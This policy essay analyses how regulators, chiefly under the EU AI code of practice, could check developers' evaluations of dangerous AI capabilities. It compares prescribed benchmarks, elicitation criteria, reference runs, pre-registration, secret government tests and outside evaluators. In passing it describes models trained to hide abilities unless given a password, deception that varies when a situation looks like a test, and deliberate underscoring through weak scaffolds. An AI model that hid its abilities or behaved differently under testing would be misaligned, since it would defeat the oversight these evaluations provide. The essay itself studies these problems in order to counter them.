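For some of the gravest risks, regulators may have no suitable public benchmark to prescribe. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the risks and abilities listed in the European code, and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers have since partly filled the gap on AI development with their own tests, such as the one in which Anthropic's model had to speed up a program for AI chips. But Anthropic chose the task, the scaffold and the threshold. Turning such a test into a reference method would mean handing it to an outsider and checking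 that it works on other companies' models.

### Judging whether elicitation was good enough

A criterion such as "state-of-the-art elicitation" avoids most of these problems. When someone invents a better scaffold, developers have to match it even if the law hasn't changed. The code also makes a major improvement in evaluation methods a reason to update a model's safety report. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that developers must normally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months.

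The experts who led the drafting favoured this approach and called the chapter the best framework of its kind, but they urged the Commission to review it regularly and hire many more people. Codex can check a food test's recovery against a number. The Commission has no such number for "state of the art", so it needs staff to read each developer's account and decide whether a better team would have got a higher score.

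The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies and found that their accounts of elicitation varied widely. That comparison predates enforcement, and the AI Office now receives more information than the public does. A model report must describe how the developer elicited and scored the model's performance, and include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

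Five samples are likely to expose only a large problem. Suppose a software bug made the model fail in 10 percent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of five samples contains the bug is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If the bug affected 30 percent of attempts, the chance would be 83 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 30 it would have a 96 percent chance of seeing even the rarer bug. But samples reveal only what went wrong in the setup the developer used, so they can't show that an untried scaffold would have worked better.

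An exemption in the code could also reward method shopping. A developer can skip outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that counts as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on "light-weight benchmarks" of general and dangerous capabilities. The code doesn't name these benchmarks.

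Suppose the new model is actually 3 percentage points better, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of 4.2 points, as on a test with about 200 questions. By chance, the new model will score no higher than the old one on 24 percent of benchmarks. If the AI Office had named two benchmarks in advance, the new model would score no higher on both, and so pass, about 6 percent of the time, assuming independent errors. If the developer could run ten benchmarks and report any two on which the new model scored no higher, it would pass about 73 percent of the time.

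That would breach the code, which requires a safety margin for measurement error and rules out the exemption if the developer has other reasons to think the risk has grown. But an official who sees only the two reported scores would have trouble noticing. The developer could also give the old model a better scaffold than the new model. Naming the benchmarks and requiring the same setup for both models would prevent most of this with little effort. The usual objection to a common scaffold is weaker here because the two models often come from the same company.

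### Free choice with disclosure

A developer could instead choose its own tests, publish every setting and defend the choice, as a drug company does with the test for a new medicine. This suits unusual models. A model that controls laboratory robots needs different tasks from one that writes code, and its developer probably knows best where it might fail. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft takes a similar view of organisations that use AI, although it is meant to help them learn about their own systems rather than prove compliance with a limit.

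When developers choose their own test methods, their results are hard to compare. If one company reports 62 percent on its own hacking test and another reports 48 percent on a different one, nobody can tell from those scores which model is more dangerous. Outsiders could run both tests on both models if they had the tasks and access to the models, but they seldom have either. Developers have also usually left even basic test settings out of their reports.

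Disclosure is also harder for tests of dangerous capabilities. A company can't safely publish detailed questions about making a virus more harmful, and published questions would end up in training data. The company can still give the questions to a regulator in confidence. Under the European code, the public may see only a summary, from which developers can remove sensitive commercial information.

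Disclosing a method doesn't make it a good one. German banks documented their models for supervisors, who approved them, but the banks still underestimated their risks. Similarly, if a developer tests an AI system with a weak scaffold, the score will be too low even if the developer fully describes the scaffold.

### Is a capability independent of the test?

A benchmark score is a method-defined quantity, like the moisture in grain. An example is "62 percent of these 500 tasks with this scaffold, one attempt and a budget of $4 per task".

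Lawmakers are usually less interested in the score than in whether somebody could use the model to break into a power company's computers. The answer doesn't depend on which test the developer ran, so it is closer to the amount of mercury in a bottle of water. But it varies with the user, since an experienced team with a month and plenty of computing power will get more out of the model than a student with an evening. A proper definition of the measurand therefore has to state the user's skill, time, tools and budget. The code's requirement to match potential misusers partly addresses this, but each developer decides who those misusers are.

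If the definition includes these resources, different methods can measure the same capability, and some will be wrong. Most of the errors will be underestimates, because a team can easily overlook something a model can do, while a valid success shows that the model can do it, at least sometimes. If two honest teams using the same resources get 42 and 78 percent from the same model, the higher result is therefore much better evidence of its capability, whereas if two sound chemical methods give 9 and 11, the true value may well lie between them.

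This suggests a different rule for disputes. For danger tests, the highest valid result could count, whoever obtained it, so a developer would gain nothing from using a weak scaffold if anyone else was likely to try a better one. Someone would have to check that the model didn't cheat or recall the answers, and the winning team would have to repeat its test on new tasks, because the highest of several noisy results is usually too high.

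Testers can make something like a sample of known content by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, as *The Elicitation Game* did. Suppose such a model solves 60 of 100 tasks with the password, and a team without the password tries everything it can and gets the model to solve 48. The team's recovery is 48 ÷ 60, or 80 percent, a recovery that Codex would accept for a contaminant at one part per million.

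Regulators could use this to set a numerical threshold for "state-of-the-art elicitation", for example by accepting only teams that recover at least 80 percent on several locked models. A team that recovered only 30 percent would be hard to trust. But a high recovery wouldn't prove that the team can find every ability of an ordinary model, because a deliberately locked ability may be easier or harder to bring out than one that needs a better scaffold.

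A model's tendencies are harder to measure than its capabilities. Whether a model deceives its users, for instance, may depend on the situation and on whether that situation looks like a test. A single figure for "honesty" is method-defined unless the tester states the range of situations the figure should represent. A regulator that sets a limit on such a figure therefore has to specify the test, or at least the situations.

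### A reference run beside the developer's best effort

Regulators don't have to choose between a fixed setup and an open one. They could require each developer to run a reference test with prescribed settings and then report its best result with any setup it likes. Buyers could compare the reference scores. For a danger test, the regulator could apply a rule resembling the banks' output floor:

result that counts = the larger of (reference run) and (developer's best valid result)

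Suppose a score of 50 percent triggers new safeguards for three hypothetical developers:

| Developer | Reference run | Developer's own method | Result that counts | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 62% | 62% | Yes |
| B | 45% | 47% | 47% | No |
| C | 52% | 44% | 52% | Yes |

The reference run shows the problem with C, whose own method gives a lower score. Comparing only reference runs would have missed A. B is harder to judge. If other developers typically gain 20 points with their own methods and B gains only 2, its model may be near its limit, or its engineers may not have tried very hard. The regulator should send an outside team to B first.

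The rule penalizes effort, because a careful developer like A ends up with extra obligations that a lazy one may escape. The regulator could reduce this penalty by adding a margin to the scores of developers that can't show good elicitation. If teams of average skill usually gain 20 points over the reference run, B's result would count as 65 percent unless B proved its recovery on locked models, which would give B a reason to do the work.

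Cost is unlikely to be a serious objection to automated reference runs. For example, running GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting on all of Snorkel AI's coding test costs about $760. Tests that need expert volunteers or a biology laboratory cost far more, so a reference run may be impractical for them.

### Registering the settings in advance

AI developers could register their tasks, settings and number of attempts with a regulator before testing, much as drug companies set their validation criteria in advance.

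Strict registration would make elicitation worse, however. Engineers improve a scaffold by watching the model fail and changing something, so they can't know the final settings at the start. A two-stage procedure would avoid this problem. The developer would experiment freely on practice tasks, register its best setup, and run it once on new tasks. The final score would be unbiased even if the developer had tried 20 setups on the practice tasks.

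Registration does less to stop a developer that wants a low score, because the developer can put little effort into the first stage and register a poor setup. For danger tests, the developer should therefore also commit to a minimum effort, such as a number of staff hours and a computing budget, and to a rule for when to stop. For example, it might continue until three successive changes to the scaffold have each added less than 1 point. A developer could still assign its weakest engineers, but the regulator might notice this from the reference run and the locked models.

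### Secret tests held by a government body

NIST is trying a form of prescribed testing that should reduce the problem of leaks. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, launched in July (NIST, 2026), tests models on data their developers have never seen. Organisations supply a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST scores every model on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the results with their uncertainty.

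The programme is still tiny. It began with three tests and results from a single model, and its first tasks involve quantum dots (minute semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. Taking part is voluntary. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of combinations of tasks, data and fields, but has set no dates. AITE shows how a government might run secret tests, but it isn't yet a way to check for dangerous capabilities.

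Keeping a test secret is difficult when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer could record the questions and later train on them. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission can order a developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's tests. The code of practice also forbids developers to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. A government laboratory could avoid the problem by running the model itself, but its copy of the model would then be a target for thieves or foreign states.

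Repeated use also makes a secret test less reliable. A developer that submits 20 versions of a model and sees every score can release the one with the luckiest score, without learning any of the questions. The host should limit the number of submissions or keep some tasks for a final run. Outsiders also can't check a secret answer key. FutureHouse could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions were public. Several independent experts would need to review a secret test before anyone relied on it, and the host could publish each set of questions when it retired them.

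A government body could set secret tasks and a fixed grader but let each developer submit its model with whatever scaffold it prefers. The developer couldn't tune the scaffold to the questions, so it would have to build one that works on this kind of task in general. Scores would be comparable as measures of the whole product, though not of the model alone. This seems better than requiring a single scaffold, at least for developers that want a high score. For danger tests, the government body should also try its own scaffolds.

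### Outside evaluators

Independent testers could repeat a developer's tests or run different ones. The European code normally requires independent testing for the most capable models, in addition to the developer's own tests. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards.

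The exceptions are broad. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to an old one, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. If the search finds nobody, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer also chooses the evaluator. The code requires the evaluator to have no financial dependence on the developer, which would presumably exclude a firm that depended on one client for its income but may not exclude one that hopes for another contract. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution far more honestly when someone other than the company being audited assigned, paid and checked them. The rules for the Commission's own experts are closer to that system. The Commission selects them and must consider any contracts they have had with any AI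 developer over at least the previous 12 months.

An independent evaluator may still use a poor scaffold, as the Princeton researchers found on CORE-Bench. An outside team with 20 days may also know the model less well than engineers who have worked on it for months. The outside team's result should never overrule a developer's higher one, but it is very useful when it is the higher of the two.

The regulator has limited staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and expected the rules to apply to 5 to 15 developers.

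A rough calculation suggests that random checks are still feasible. Suppose ten developers each send two reports a year covering the four risks in the code (biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), for a total of 80 assessments. If the AI Office repeated a fifth of them, as in Gujarat, and each took four people 20 working days, it would need 16 × 80 = 1,280 person-days, or about six full-time staff. Repeating all 80 would take 29 staff, most of the unit. The harder part may be finding six people who are better at elicitation than the developers' own engineers.

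### Experiments that would settle the choice

Researchers could test directly whether people shop for methods that give the scores they want. They could give the same models to many skilled teams and promise some a bonus for a high score, some a bonus for a low score, and the rest a flat fee. Each team would have to follow one of three sets of rules. The first would prescribe the whole setup, the second would require state-of-the-art elicitation, and the third would allow any method that the team disclosed and defended.

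The gap between the high-bonus and low-bonus teams would show how much method shopping each set of rules allows. If some of the models had locked abilities, the flat-fee teams' results would show how close each set of rules comes to the truth. Suppose the prescribed setup gives a gap of 1 point and a recovery of 55 percent, while the criterion gives a gap of 8 points and a recovery of 85 percent. A buyer comparing models might prefer the prescribed setup, but a regulator worried about dangerous abilities should prefer the criterion. If the standard deviation of scores between teams is 8 points, about 17 teams in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point gap.

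Supporters of criteria also need evidence that a regulator can recognise good elicitation. Each team in this experiment could write the kind of report that the European code requires, and officials could then estimate the team's recovery from the report alone. If their estimates tracked the real figures, the AI Office could enforce Appendix 3.2 largely by reviewing reports. If they did no better than chance, the office would have to run its own tests or prescribe more of the method.

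Whether a public test can serve as a reference method depends largely on how quickly publication inflates its scores. A standards body could measure this by writing 1,000 tasks, dividing them at random into two halves, publishing one and keeping the other secret. New models should at first score about the same on both. If after a year new models averaged 80 percent on the public half and 71 percent on the secret half, publication would have inflated scores by about 9 points. If the gap stayed near zero for several years, a public reference test would be practical.

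Researchers should also run a dozen models from different companies through five or six scaffolds. If the models rank in nearly the same order on every scaffold, the scaffold matters little for comparisons, and a regulator can prescribe almost any of them. Reversals like the one on CORE-Bench would be a reason to fix the tasks and leave the choice of scaffold open.
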